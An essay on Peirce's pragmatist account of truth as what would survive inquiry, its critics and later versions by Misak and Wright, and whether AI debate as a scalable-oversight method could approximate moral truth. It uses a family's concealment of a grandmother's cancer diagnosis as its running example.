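# Moral truth as the end of inquiry, and whether AI debate could approximate it

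## What do "truth as the end of inquiry" and "AI debate" mean?

The end-of-inquiry account of truth holds that a true belief is one that would survive inquiry, however long people continued it. It goes back to the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), a founder of pragmatism, who wrote mainly about scientific belief. Some later pragmatists, including Cheryl Misak of the University of Toronto, extend it to ethics. They say a moral belief is true if no further argument or experience would ever overturn it. AI debate, a much newer idea from a different field, is a method in which AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge, who picks the winner and may know far less than they do. In both, a claim's standing depends on whether it survives objections, which raises the question of whether AI debate could tell people anything about moral truth.

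May a family hide a terminal diagnosis from a grandmother who has not asked about it? KQED's *Lots Of Love And One Big Lie* recounts how the film-maker Lulu Wang's relatives decided that they could, hoping to spare her grandmother needless fear, and how Wang later turned the episode into *The Farewell* (2019). In the film, which the bioethicist Klugman discusses in *BioethicsTV*, the grandmother has stage 4 lung cancer and about three months to live.

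In China, relatives often decide whether a patient is told about a cancer diagnosis. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, interviewed 41 relatives of cancer patients in Jiangsu province. One described an eldest uncle who refused to let the family tell Grandma. His youngest brother, who was paying for most of the treatment, agreed with him, and everyone else went along. Hu and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of Chinese studies in which 89.6% of patients wanted to know their diagnosis, while half of the relatives chose to conceal it. The two figures come from different samples, and the second has a wide margin, from 33% to 67%. Of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, 70.5% favoured telling patients directly, but 72.1% left the decision to the family in practice. *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress*,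 a 2026 interview study, found that relatives' requests to conceal a diagnosis were physicians' most frequent source of moral conflict.

*Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* gives the standard professional advice that doctors should tell the family the medical team will not lie, and should ask the patient whether she wants to hear the news herself or leave it to her relatives. That helps, though asking a grandmother how much she wants to know already tells her something.

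These figures don't settle the moral question. Someone could accept that nine in ten patients want to know and still think that this grandmother, who has not asked, may be the tenth, or grant that the news will terrify her and still think she has a right to hear it. Suppose a niece weighs all this and concludes that it would be wrong for them to hide the news. What would it mean for her conclusion to be true?

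### Three readings of "they may not"

A moral realist takes the sentence at face value, as reporting a fact about what the family is doing, much as "she has lung cancer" reports a fact about the grandmother's body. That fact holds whatever anyone would conclude about it. Dancy (2011) argues in *Moral realism* that people cannot make an act right by agreeing that it is right, any more than they can make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is safe.

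Constructivists deny that there is any such independent fact for the family to find. For them, "They may not" is true if a suitable procedure of reasoning would yield a principle against the concealment, for example if the grandmother, her children and her doctors would all accept such a principle while reasoning as equals, without knowing who was going to fall ill. The family's actual agreement in Jiangsu, with the uncle leading and the brother paying, has no weight by itself.

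A pragmatist like Peirce holds that "they may not" is true if the belief would stand up to every reason and experience that inquiry could bring against it. These would include arguments about whose illness it is, and the testimony of patients who found out late and of relatives who kept the secret to the end and had to live with that.

Philosophers also use "realist" more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) requires only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them succeed, and notes that some accounts add independence from human thought. A pragmatist could accept the loose definition but not the independence, so the stronger sense is more useful for comparing pragmatism with realism. Constructivism is also defined by what it denies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes it as the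 view that if there are normative truths, they do not rest on facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions.

The pragmatist reading uses "inquiry" in a special sense. For Peirce, inquiry is the process that takes people from doubt to stable belief, and the belief must be stable because it responds to reasons and experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) points out that some very durable beliefs would not stand up to investigation. The Jiangsu family's belief was stable once the uncle had spoken, but only because of his authority as the uncle. Peirce reworded his account several times between 1878 and 1908, and its mature form requires neither that inquiry ever stop nor that everyone come to agree. The "end" in "end of inquiry" is therefore a limit that no one will reach. Routledge, which publishes Misak's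 *Truth, Politics, Morality*, summarises her version without mentioning an end, saying that a true belief is one that inquiry could not improve upon.

*Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* says that, on this account, anyone who believes or asserts something aims at a belief that could withstand any future arguments and evidence. So the uncle who declares that nobody must tell Grandma owes his niece an answer to her reasons, and he can't meet that obligation by appealing to his seniority.

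### Being able to be true, and being able to be wrong

All three readings assume that "they may not" is truth-apt, meaning that it can be true or false. Non-cognitivists deny this. On their view, the uncle and the niece are expressing attitudes or trying to influence each other, not reporting anything that could be true. Error theorists accept that moral sentences are truth-apt but hold that none of them is true. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, describes John Mackie, the best-known error theorist, as granting that moral talk consists of genuine assertions but arguing that their truth would require something metaphysically outlandish, namely things whose mere existence gives people reasons.

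If the non-cognitivists are right, there is no moral truth for debate to look for, and if Mackie is right, the search makes sense but will always fail. Misak (2026), in *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, argues against the idea that different kinds of belief call for different concepts of truth, and defends a single pragmatist account for every truth-apt belief. The niece's belief about the concealment would then be tested in the same way as the oncologist's belief about the tumour. It is harder to say whether a moral belief can be tested this way at all, since it seems to predict so little.

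Fallibilism is the view that any of our beliefs might turn out to be false, which is different from doubting that there is any truth. The niece can hold her belief firmly, for good reasons, and still be wrong. Dancy, a realist on this point, insists that careful and honest thought doesn't guarantee the right answer. A pragmatist can reach the same conclusion for a different reason. If truth depends on how a belief would fare against all future reasons, nobody can ever be certain of having reached it. The niece can show at most that her belief has held up so far, because someone may later think of a reason that overturns it (philosophers call this a defeater).

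### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit, each trying to support its own answer and expose flaws in the other's. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one system's win is the other's loss. The systems learn by playing the game many times, with winning as their reward. In the original design they can give the same answer, though later experiments mostly assign them opposite ones.

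In the grandmother's case, one system might defend "they may not" by pointing out that nearly all patients want to know. Its opponent could reply that she has had every chance to ask and hasn't. The first system might then say that she has no reason to ask, because her relatives keep telling her that it is only a lump. (Hu and colleagues interviewed relatives who told a patient this and got the doctor to repeat it, because the patient trusted the doctor more.) The opponent would then have to explain why her silence suggests she doesn't want to know, when she has been told a false story. Whatever the verdict, a judge who had never thought about the difference between not asking and having no reason to ask would have learned something.

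The game was meant to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A person who cannot tell whether a system's answer is right may still be able to tell which of two systems has the better argument about it. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, likens this to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. The approach depends on the conjecture that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists debate among the primary approaches to supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly.

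The inventors of AI debate were less sure from the start that it would work for ethics. Irving and colleagues wrote that someone could easily believe in debate for telling a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog and still be sceptical about using it for complex moral questions. They also wondered whether arguments would move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. OpenAI's announcement listed debates on value-laden questions, with biased human judges, among the things still to test.

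### Ground truth, and what a verdict can do

Such tests are hard to run because experimenters often lack ground truth, meaning an answer they know independently of the debate and can check the verdict against. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) could score their judges because they wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic, picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards.

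Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) write in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that real moral decisions cannot be checked against an answer key, and that debate's need for ground truth undercuts its use on contested questions. Researchers had already run into this problem in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), where they staged debates on subjective questions and could not measure the judge's accuracy.

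Ground truth is different from truth, however. A realist thinks that there is a true answer about the grandmother and that nobody has an independent answer key. The pragmatist agrees on both points, for different reasons. Without an answer key, we lose the easy way to find out whether a debate is any good.

It also matters whether the verdict is evidence of an independent truth or makes something true. A thermometer gives evidence of a temperature that would be the same if the thermometer were broken, whereas there is no fact about who won an election apart from the votes and the rules for counting them. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws this distinction within ethics. Substantive realists think there are correct procedures for answering moral questions because there are independent moral truths for the procedures to track. On her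 own view, procedural realism, the explanation runs the other way, and moral questions have answers because some ways of working them out are correct.

For a realist, then, an AI debate can only measure moral truth, and may do so badly. A constructivist does believe that some procedures make moral claims true, but she has idealised ones in mind. Unless she has reason to think that a few rounds of argument in front of one judge meet the conditions, she too should treat the verdict only as evidence of what the proper procedure would yield. The pragmatist also treats the verdict roughly as a measurement. Today's verdict may indicate how a belief would fare in the long run, but if an argument next week reverses the verdict, it was not true in the meantime. Pragmatists tend to set aside the question of whether endless inquiry itself *makes* a belief true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia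 of Philosophy, their theories turn attention from what makes a statement true to what people mean or do in calling it true.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggest that when a question is too hard for the person answering it, the right answer could be the one she would give with help overcoming her biases, all the knowledge in the world, and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, and Irving and Askell present debate as an attempt to approximate it. This is close to Peirce's account of truth, but their answer belongs to a particular person, and they expect disagreements between people and between cultures to persist even at reflective equilibrium. The uncle and the niece might each think forever and still disagree. Irving and Askell also set aside whether any action is objectively good, because such goodness is not yet available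 for training an AI system. Peirce's account gives less room on both points, since a true belief has to hold up against everyone's reasons.

A debate about the grandmother may not be inquiry in the pragmatist's sense. Peirce's inquirer starts from a real doubt, whereas the debaters start with a side to defend and win by persuading a judge, who may defer to confidence or fluency much as the family in Jiangsu deferred to the uncle. Even if a debate can be inquiry, we would still need to know when its verdict approximates what endless inquiry would sustain. There is no answer key, so the evidence would have to come from the debate itself and from what happens to its verdict when someone later gives a reason that neither system had raised.

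## What did Peirce claim about truth, and does the claim survive its critics?

Peirce's account of truth starts from his account of belief. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he argued that a belief is a habit, which may have no effect for years but determines how a person acts when the occasion arises. Doubt is an uneasy state with no such habit behind it. Peirce called the struggle to escape doubt "inquiry", though he admitted that the word was not always apt.

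The doubt that starts an inquiry has to be real. Phrasing a sentence as a question does not start one, and neither does following the old philosophical advice to begin by questioning everything. Inquiry can start from whatever the people involved do not in fact doubt, so it does not need foundations that nobody could doubt. It ends when the doubt does, and Peirce concluded that its only object is to settle opinion. He wrote that we may think we want a true opinion and not merely a firm one, but we are satisfied as soon as we have a firm one, whether it is true or false.

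This looks like an unpromising start for a theory of truth, because some ways of settling an opinion are terrible. Peirce compared four methods of doing it.

### Four ways to settle an opinion

The method of tenacity is to pick an answer, keep repeating it and avoid anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, in case its fallacies turned him against free trade. Peirce did not call such people irrational, since they have not set out to be rational, but he thought they could not keep the method up among other people. They meet neighbours who think differently, and in some saner moment it occurs to them that their neighbours' opinions may be as good as their own.

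Under the method of authority, a state or church maintains belief by teaching an official doctrine, keeping people ignorant of reasons to doubt it and terrifying dissenters into silence. Peirce rated this method far above tenacity and credited it with majestic results, including the great monuments of Egypt and Siam. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and a few people will always notice that other countries and centuries have believed something else. They see that only the accident of their upbringing made them believe as they do. A niece who learned how hospitals abroad talk to cancer patients might come to see her uncle's ruling in this way.

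The a priori method lets people talk freely and settle on whatever they find agreeable to reason. Peirce thought most metaphysics came about this way. Plato, for example, liked the idea that the distances between the heavenly spheres match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. But taste follows fashion, which Peirce illustrated with a moral example. A man consults only his conscience and concludes that polygamy is licentious. Then he learns that Hindus find the Christian treatment of women immoral, and he realises how far accident has shaped moral sentiment, including his own.

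That leaves the method of science, which settles belief by something our thinking cannot affect. Its basic hypothesis is that there are real things, that they act on everyone's senses according to regular laws, and that anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about them will reach the one true conclusion. Peirce did not claim to have proved this, but he said that practising the method, unlike the others, never leads people to doubt it. He also pointed out that science is the only method people can misapply by its own standard. A state that persecutes heretics cannot misapply the method of authority, because the only test of that method is what the state thinks.

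Misak, in her 1991 book *Truth and the End of Inquiry*, thinks this is not enough to rule out the other three methods. Peirce's case rests on a psychological guess that people who meet disagreement will begin to doubt, but a sect with a guru can write off everyone who disagrees as incompetent. She tries to repair the case by arguing that genuine belief has to be sensitive to evidence, so brainwashing produces some other mental state. Kappner, in *Why Should We Adopt the Scientific Method?*, objects that nobody uses the word "belief" like that. One of Peirce's own examples of belief was the Assassins, who rushed to their deaths at their leader's command because they thought obedience would earn them everlasting happiness. We can't explain what they did without saying that they believed it.

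Kappner is right about the word "belief", but the end-of-inquiry account doesn't need Misak's repair. A pragmatist can grant that the Assassins had beliefs, and add that a belief's truth depends on how it would fare in an inquiry that responds to reasons and experience. The drawback is that she builds responsiveness to reasons into the account from the start, whereas Peirce had hoped to show that the failure of the other methods would drive people to it.

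### The pragmatic maxim and the "fated" opinion

A few months later, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce published the rule that philosophers now call the pragmatic maxim. The paper distinguishes three grades of clearness. A person reaches the first if she can recognise instances of a thing, and the second if she can define it. To reach the third, she must say what practical effects she would expect the thing to have, and Peirce held that her idea of those effects is the whole of her idea of the thing. To call a body heavy, for example, is to expect it to fall when nothing holds it up. Peirce applied the rule to the Catholic doctrine that consecrated wine is literally blood while keeping every sensible property of wine. He called the doctrine senseless jargon because it does not change what anyone would expect of the wine.

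Most people can use the word "true" without trouble, which is the lowest of Peirce's three grades of clarity about a concept. The middle grade is being able to define it. Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, places the correspondence theory there, since it defines a true belief as one that corresponds to reality. Peirce did not think the theory false, but he thought it left out what to expect if a belief is true. On Legg's reading, one thing to expect is that further inquiry will not overturn the belief.

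Peirce's model was the measurement of the speed of light. One investigator works it out from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use laboratory apparatus. Their results differ at first but draw together as each improves his method. Peirce thought all research goes this way, and that a force outside the investigators carries them to the same conclusion even if they start from opposite views. This led to his best-known formula, that truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". By "fated" he meant only what is sure to happen, as we are all fated to die.

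Legg quotes a more everyday example. If Peirce persuaded himself, and everyone else who had seen it, that the inkstand on his table was an optical illusion, a camera, a pair of scales or a new witness would sooner or later force them to notice it again. Pragmatists use the term "recalcitrant experience" for experience that forces itself on us against what we believed or wanted.

Peirce saw that he might seem to contradict himself, because he had defined the real as whatever does not depend on what anybody thinks of it and then explained it as the object of an opinion. He answered that reality is independent of what you, or I, or any finite number of people think, though not of thought in general. Human perversity might even lead everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the species lasted, but that proposition would still not be the one that investigation, carried far enough,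 would have led to.

### From fate to hope

Peirce's 1878 formula is a bold prediction. The wording around it varies between printings. In the version quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the followers of science are "fully persuaded" that investigation will give one answer to every question it can be applied to. In other copies, they are "animated by a cheerful hope" that it will. Over the next thirty years, Peirce moved from the first attitude to the second.

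In 1901 Peirce described truth as agreement with the "ideal limit towards which endless investigation would tend to bring scientific belief". He took the word "limit" from mathematics, where a sequence of numbers has the limit L if its terms eventually come and stay within any margin of L, however small. The sequence 3, 3.1, 3.14, 3.141 and so on has the limit π. The error after n decimal places is less than 10⁻ⁿ, but no term ever equals π. He hoped that the error in scientific statements would go on shrinking in the same way.

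The comparison shows well that a process without a last step can still have a definite result. Peirce makes a related point in an early manuscript, where he calls the ultimate opinion an ideal because more experience and reasoning are always possible. But the comparison is too favorable to inquiry. Mathematicians can define π without mentioning its digits, so they can prove that the digits converge and know how large the error can be at each step, while inquirers have no such proof or bound.

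Peirce also concluded that a statement can be true only if it does not claim to be exactly true. Bertrand Russell objected that, by this standard, Epimenides, the Cretan who said that Cretans always lie, would be wise. The objection is unfair because Peirce was asking for statements that acknowledge the limits of their precision. For example, "π is 3.14159 to five decimal places" is true, although "π is 3.14159" is false.

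By 1908 Peirce no longer asserted that inquiry converges. He told Lady Welby, an English philosopher of language, that he did not hold it infallibly true that there is any belief a person would reach by inquiring far enough. "I only say that that alone is what I call Truth," he added. He now claimed only that a question's true answer, if it has one, is the answer inquiry would arrive at. Legg reports that Christopher Hookway describes the change as a move from fate to a regulative hope, an assumption people have to make in order to inquire, without knowing that it is true.

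Legg defends the hope on two grounds. People who expect their efforts to converge on one answer are more likely to find whatever truth there is, and it makes little sense to inquire into a question while assuming it has no answer. These are reasons to adopt the hope, but they aren't evidence that it will come true. Someone lost in a forest has to suppose there is a way out in order to look for one, even if there is none. Still, the 1908 letter answers Russell's other complaint, that any reading of Peirce on convergence commits him to a rash assertion, because by then Peirce was not asserting that inquiry would converge.

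### Beliefs that nothing would overturn

Misak's version drops both fate and the limit of inquiry. She holds that a true belief is one that would withstand doubt however far we could fruitfully inquire into the matter, and she uses Peirce's word "indefeasible" for such beliefs. This standard is easier to apply than one based on a limit, because it concerns one belief at a time and doesn't require anyone to measure how far a theory is from that limit.

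Misak insists that this is an elucidation of truth, not a definition. A definition would say that a hypothesis is true if, and only if, people would believe it once they had inquired as far as they fruitfully could. *Truth, Inquiry and the Settlement of Belief* (Reyes Cárdenas 2017) contrasts that definition with what Misak takes from Peirce, which is only that if a hypothesis is true, people who inquired into it would come to believe it. In her 1991 book, Misak compared this weaker claim to a list of the chief symptoms of truth, or what one should expect of it. Such a list tells us how to look for truth but not what it is. Hilary Putnam did equate truth with idealised justification for a time, but later withdrew the claim.

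The one-way claim "if it is true, it will survive" implies that a belief which fails is false, but not that a belief which survives is true. Misak fills this gap with a practical argument, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that if we reached a stage where we could no longer improve on a belief, there would be no point in withholding the title "true" from it. That is a reason to call the belief true, but a critic may still ask whether it is true. Misak also doesn't always keep to the one-way claim. Reyes Cárdenas also quotes her as writing that truth *is* the property of beliefs that would meet no recalcitrant experience, which sounds much like a definition. Peirce's maxim that our idea of a thing is only our idea of its effects leaves little room for truth to be anything more than its effects.

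Her 2026 paper borrows a better formulation from the British philosopher David Wiggins, who lists "marks" of truth, features that every truth has. One mark is that people will agree on a true belief under favourable circumstances, and that the best explanation of their agreement will depend on the belief being true. Agreement alone isn't enough, because deference to the uncle would explain the Jiangsu relatives' agreement whether or not they were right.

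Crispin Wright offers a more exact notion, superassertibility, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). A claim p is superassertible if some accessible state of information warrants p, and every improvement of that state warrants it too. In symbols, with W(I, p) for "I warrants p" and J ≥ I for "J is I or an improvement on I":

∃I [ W(I, p) and, for every J ≥ I, W(J, p) ]

An improvement may add new information, or it may come from closer scrutiny of how people arrived at what they already had.

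Superassertibility is different from eventual agreement. People can all come to agree on p through fear or fashion when nothing warrants it, and p is then not superassertible. It is also possible for p to be superassertible although nobody ever believes it, because the definition requires that people could reach the state I, not that they ever do. They may investigate forever and keep missing the one archive that holds the evidence they need.

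The definition also doesn't guarantee a single answer by itself. Suppose one state of information warrants p and would still warrant it however people improved that state, while a different state does the same for the denial of p. Then p and its denial would both be superassertible. To exclude this, we have to assume that any two states of information have a common improvement, one that builds on both. That common state would have to warrant both p and its denial, which no coherent state does. The assumption looks harmless for telescope readings, but less obviously so where the order in which people encounter reasons affects how they judge them.

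Wright proposes that truth in some areas, including ethics, is superassertibility, while truth in other areas may be correspondence with the facts. Misak rejects this division because it invites the reply that only correspondence is real truth and that ethics has only a substitute for it.

### The last man and the last theory

In 1939 Russell took the "end" of inquiry to be its final day, a reading that only the word "ultimately" in Peirce's 1878 formula supports. Russell observed that the last man on earth will presumably spend his time keeping warm and finding food, so there is no reason to think his opinions wiser than ours. Legg replies that "end" here means aim, as in "means and end". Peirce had already answered the objection in the 1878 essay, where he wrote that if our species dies out and another arises with the ability and the wish to investigate, the true opinion is the one that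 they would come to.

Mark Johnston objects that Peirce's claim requires every truth to follow from an ideal theory at the limit of inquiry. But the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent theory leaves some truths of arithmetic unprovable if it contains enough arithmetic and a mechanical procedure could list its axioms. So some truths would not follow from the ideal theory, and truth can't be what follows from it.

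Legg finds a mistake in the first step of Johnston's argument. Peirce can hold that every question would be answered at some time without holding that there is a time when all of them have been answered, just as everyone can have a loving father without one father loving everyone. His view therefore doesn't require an ideal theory. Even if there were one, the truths of arithmetic might belong to it without following from its other claims, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to a growing body of belief whose axioms no mechanical procedure could list in advance. Johnston's argument works against a reading of the 1878 formula on which "the opinion" fated to win agreement is a single grand theory, but not against Misak or Wright, who consider claims one by one.

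### What "nearer to the truth" could mean

The American philosopher W. V. Quine objected in 1960 to Peirce's use of the idea of a limit. A sequence approaches its limit by getting nearer to it, and Quine pointed out that "nearer than" is defined for numbers but not for theories. We can say that 3.14 is nearer to π than 3.1 is, but we have no such measure of how far Newton's physics is from the truth.

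Peirce's defenders have given several answers. Robert Almeder suggests that the limit applies to the probability that a given statement is correct, which approaches 1. Misak concedes Quine's point, since inquiry can go badly wrong for generations, and keeps only the idea of what inquiry would finally settle on. Legg thinks this distorts the passages where Peirce plainly talks of approach. Peter Skagestad says that the idea of approach is vague in young sciences and becomes exact in mature ones. With enough measurements of the speed of light, scientists can make it as probable as they like that the result lies within any margin they choose. He is right about the statistics provided that the measurements share no error. If every instrument reads slightly high, more measurements only bring scientists closer to a value that is too high.

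Legg gives up on absolute distance and compares theories in pairs. If two theories are identical except that one contains an extra hypothesis, and that hypothesis correctly predicts something the other theory does not, then the theory with the extra hypothesis is nearer to the truth. We can judge this from within inquiry. A new hypothesis may, however, bring false predictions along with true ones. Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun implied that Mercury and Venus should change noticeably in size over the year, which was false by the science of the time. Astronomers adopted the theory in growing numbers anyway because its successes were so striking, and Galileo and Kepler later cleared away the failures. Legg therefore looks only at new predictive success and does not try to count true predictions against false ones, since predictions, as Peirce had said, are not units.

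This gives "nearer" a clear sense within a family of theories that grow out of one another, but it does not rank two rival theories when each predicts something the other misses. Trusting that later work will mend every failure, as Legg says scientists must, also takes a good deal of faith. The approach ties progress to prediction, which suits astronomy better than ethics, and Peirce did not think his account of truth suited practical moral problems. However, Quine's objection counts against Peirce's 1901 account of truth as a limit, and against the 1878 passage where results move steadily towards a "destined centre". It does not affect the account of truth as indefeasibility, because a belief can be one that would survive further inquiry without anyone knowing how near it is to the truth.

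### Churchill's sneezes

In 1986 the Australian realist J. J. C. Smart gave the example of the claim that Winston Churchill sneezed twice more than Franklin Roosevelt on a certain date in 1941. Presumably the claim is true or false, but no evidence seems to remain, so inquiry would never settle it. A pragmatist apparently has to say that there is no truth about it. Others have made the same objection using the number of dinosaurs that ever lived, or the number of cakes on a tray at a party years ago.

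Peirce raised the problem himself in 1878, with the lost books of the ancients as one of his examples, and answered that nobody can be sure what we will not know in a few hundred years. He liked to tell how the French philosopher Auguste Comte gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something science could never discover, shortly before the spectroscope began to reveal it. Smart was not persuaded, because he thought he knew enough science to know that nobody would ever count those sneezes. The story about Comte shows that people are bad at picking out unanswerable questions, but Smart can concede this because he needs only one such question to exist. His objection is a serious problem for the 1878 essay, which holds out a solution to any question with a clear meaning, but less so for Peirce's position in 1908, when he could say that he only hoped for one.

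But the difficulty returns in the later versions, in a form that depends on the wording. Misak claims that if a hypothesis is true, something would eventually impinge on inquirers to convince them of it. Nothing will ever convince anyone about Churchill's sneezes, so neither the claim about them nor its denial can be true. Reyes Cárdenas accepts this and gives up bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Misak's other formulation is that a true belief would never be overturned. On this wording, the claim that Churchill sneezed the extra times can be true, since no evidence will turn up against it. But no evidence will turn up against its denial either, and they cannot both be true, so survival alone is not enough for truth. A pragmatist who wants a sufficient condition must also require, as Wright does, that something warrants the belief in the first place, which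 again implies that there is no truth about the sneezes.

Facts that inquiry can no longer recover are a real problem for Peirce's account, and no rewording of it has removed the problem. How serious the problem is depends on the question. Few people will care about lost facts about sneezes, but the same problem arises for what a grandmother wanted to know if she died before anyone asked her.

Johnston goes further and imagines things that no one could detect even in principle, which he calls Enigmas. Legg applies the pragmatic maxim and replies that the hypothesis that there are Enigmas is meaningless because it gives us nothing to expect. A realist who rejects the maxim has no reason to accept this reply. Another problem, called the conditional fallacy, arises when inquiring into a fact would change it. "Nobody will ever look into this" may be true, but anyone who looked into it would make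 it false, so a pragmatist needs an exception for claims about inquiry itself.

### Working for what nobody could recognise

Richard Rorty, himself a pragmatist, thought that truth could not be a goal of inquiry. Reyes Cárdenas quotes his slogan, "You can only work for what you could recognize." Someone might overturn a belief that everyone had held for a thousand years, so inquirers could never tell that they had reached the truth. Rorty advised them to aim at beliefs they can justify to their peers. He added that an ideal audience, whose agreement would guarantee truth, is as impossible as a largest integer.

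The remark about integers doesn't damage Peirce's account. The sequence 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … has the limit 0 although it has no last term, and for the same reason the account needs no final audience. The slogan is harder to answer because it applies to every wording from 1878 to Misak's. Reyes Cárdenas replies that keeping the notion of truth gives inquirers norms to work by. This is correct, but it doesn't explain how anyone can aim at something she would not recognise.

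People fairly often pursue goals they could never confirm they had reached, though. An engineer wants her bridge never to fall down, and although she will not be there to confirm that it never did, she can recognise a crack. Similarly, nobody can recognise that a belief is indefeasible, but almost anybody can sometimes recognise a good objection to it. Rorty might answer that the engineer is really working for a bridge without visible cracks, and that adding "never" changes nothing she does. But wanting the bridge to stand gives her a reason to keep looking after the inspectors have signed the form and gone home, which she would not have if she wanted only to satisfy them. Likewise, a family that aims only at agreement can stop once the relatives agree, while a niece who wants to know whether they are right still has a reason to ask patients who found out late.

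## Can moral questions be inquired into in Peirce's sense?

A niece who asks such patients assumes that their answers can count for or against a moral belief. Peirce wrote on both sides of this question. In a manuscript of 1911 he extended his account of truth to ethics, calling good morals "the kind of human behavior that would come to be approved" if people carried the study of right behavior far enough. Ten years earlier he had written that ethics has to rest on observed facts, by which he meant facts of everyday life that no sceptic had ever really questioned, not special scientific observation.

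Peirce also suggested a looser idea in the 1911 manuscript, that a textbook might define ethics as the theory of how to do as one would like, if one had thought enough about what one would find satisfactory. Two people could each think enough and still find different things satisfactory, so this definition doesn't guarantee one answer for everybody.

At other times Peirce seemed to rule moral inquiry out. In lectures of 1898 he left "vital matters", the urgent questions of how to live, to instinct and custom. Science could pursue eternal truths over generations because it had nothing at stake, but people deciding how to live needed answers promptly. He admitted that this view "implies conservatism". In 1905 he described ethics as a composite photograph of the consciences of a community's members, a traditional standard that people accept with "a silly pretence of critical examination". If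 that was his considered view, the niece should ask what is usually done instead of consulting patients.

### Instinct and the three-month deadline

Misak (2002) argues in *C. S. Peirce on Vital Matters* that these passages fit together better than they seem to. Two years earlier, she had written that Peirce said only unhelpful things about ethics.

Part of her explanation is biographical. Peirce had planned to lecture on logic in 1898, but his friend William James asked him to "be a good boy" and choose a more popular subject, perhaps topics of vital importance. Peirce took offence and spent part of the lectures sneering at vital importance, though less than he had in his drafts. Gava, in *Peirce on vital matters and the scientific method*, replies that pique can't be the whole explanation, because Peirce made similar claims in other writings of the period and later.

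Misak's better argument is that Peirce used "instinct" for the undoubted beliefs and habits of reasoning from which every inquiry starts, including inquiry in chemistry, and so did not oppose it to inquiry. Scientists also rely on instinct when they guess at a hypothesis worth testing. So ethics starts from instinct as every other inquiry does, and its starting points can change. Even in the 1898 lectures, Peirce allowed that sentiment may sometimes give way to reason. He thought it unwise for a man to change his moral code hastily on the basis of a philosophy of ethics, and gave the example of a man who takes up incest for that reason. In 1902 he complained that morality "destroys its own vitality by resisting change".

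Peirce also said that belief has no place in science, because a scientist can wait five centuries for an answer. Misak thinks this was a mistake, since scientists do not drop well-supported theories after one bad result. She prefers a draft from 1902, in which Peirce says the scientist can wait five centuries as a member of the scientific world, but must be ready the next morning to act on a hypothesis or reject it. The niece is in much the same position.

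Scholars disagree about what Peirce's 1898 advice meant. Christopher Hookway reads it as a warning against self-deception. He argues that the beliefs we act on always have causes besides our reasons for them, so we shouldn't imagine that our practical choices are purely rational. Gava objects that this would apply to every practical choice, yet Peirce was happy for people to reason about everyday business. On Gava's reading, the advice covers only situations where the stakes are high, the right belief is uncertain and time is short. Instinct is the safer guide there because it has been slowly corrected over generations. But instinctive beliefs are vague, so reason does better when people want a definite answer and can wait for it.

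The grandmother's family meets all three of Gava's conditions. She has about three months, and whatever her relatives do this week will rest on the beliefs they already have. But people were asking long before she fell ill whether a family may hide a diagnosis, and they can keep asking after she dies. Peirce's advice to trust instinct applies to her relatives' decision and leaves the general question open to inquiry. Even for the relatives it isn't very good advice, because the uncle and the niece have conflicting instincts.

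Peirce separated acting well from being right. In 1902 he described a man who seriously considers what his duty is but overlooks certain aspects of the case, and so reaches the opposite of the conclusion he would otherwise have reached. Peirce thought that this man should still follow his conscience, although he is mistaken. He called morals "half subjective, half objective", placing them between rationality and taste, which he called purely subjective. By this standard the uncle may do right to follow his conscience and keep quiet, and still be wrong about what the family owes his mother. Peirce could therefore apply his account of truth to ethics without contradicting himself, and he sometimes did.

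### Experience without the senses

Peirce's maxim requires a belief to give us something to expect, so that experience can surprise us. Misak argues that moral beliefs can do this even though nobody sees or measures wrongness, because Peirce understood experience broadly. He counted anything that forces itself on us, whether or not it comes through the senses and whether or not we know its source.

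Mathematics was Peirce's main example of non-sensory experience. Mathematicians change a diagram or formula and observe the result, which may surprise them. Peirce discussed the belief that the diagonal of a square is incommensurable with its side, meaning that no fraction gives the exact ratio of their lengths. No measurement could show this, because any reading on a ruler is a fraction. But someone who hopes to find such a fraction can experiment on paper. By Pythagoras' theorem the square of the ratio is 2, so she writes the ratio as a/b in lowest terms and gets a² = 2b². Then a² is even, so a is even, and she can write a = 2c. Substituting gives 4c² = 2b², or b² = 2c², so b is even too. But a and b can't both be even if the fraction is in lowest terms, so the fraction she hoped to find does not exist.

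Peirce thought that this inner world presses on us less than the outer one and is easier for us to change, but that it "has its surprises for us, sometimes". He drew no sharp boundary between the two. He also did not think that every serious belief easily meets the requirement. In three drafts of a paper on the reality of God, he set out to trace what we should expect if God is real, but broke off each time.

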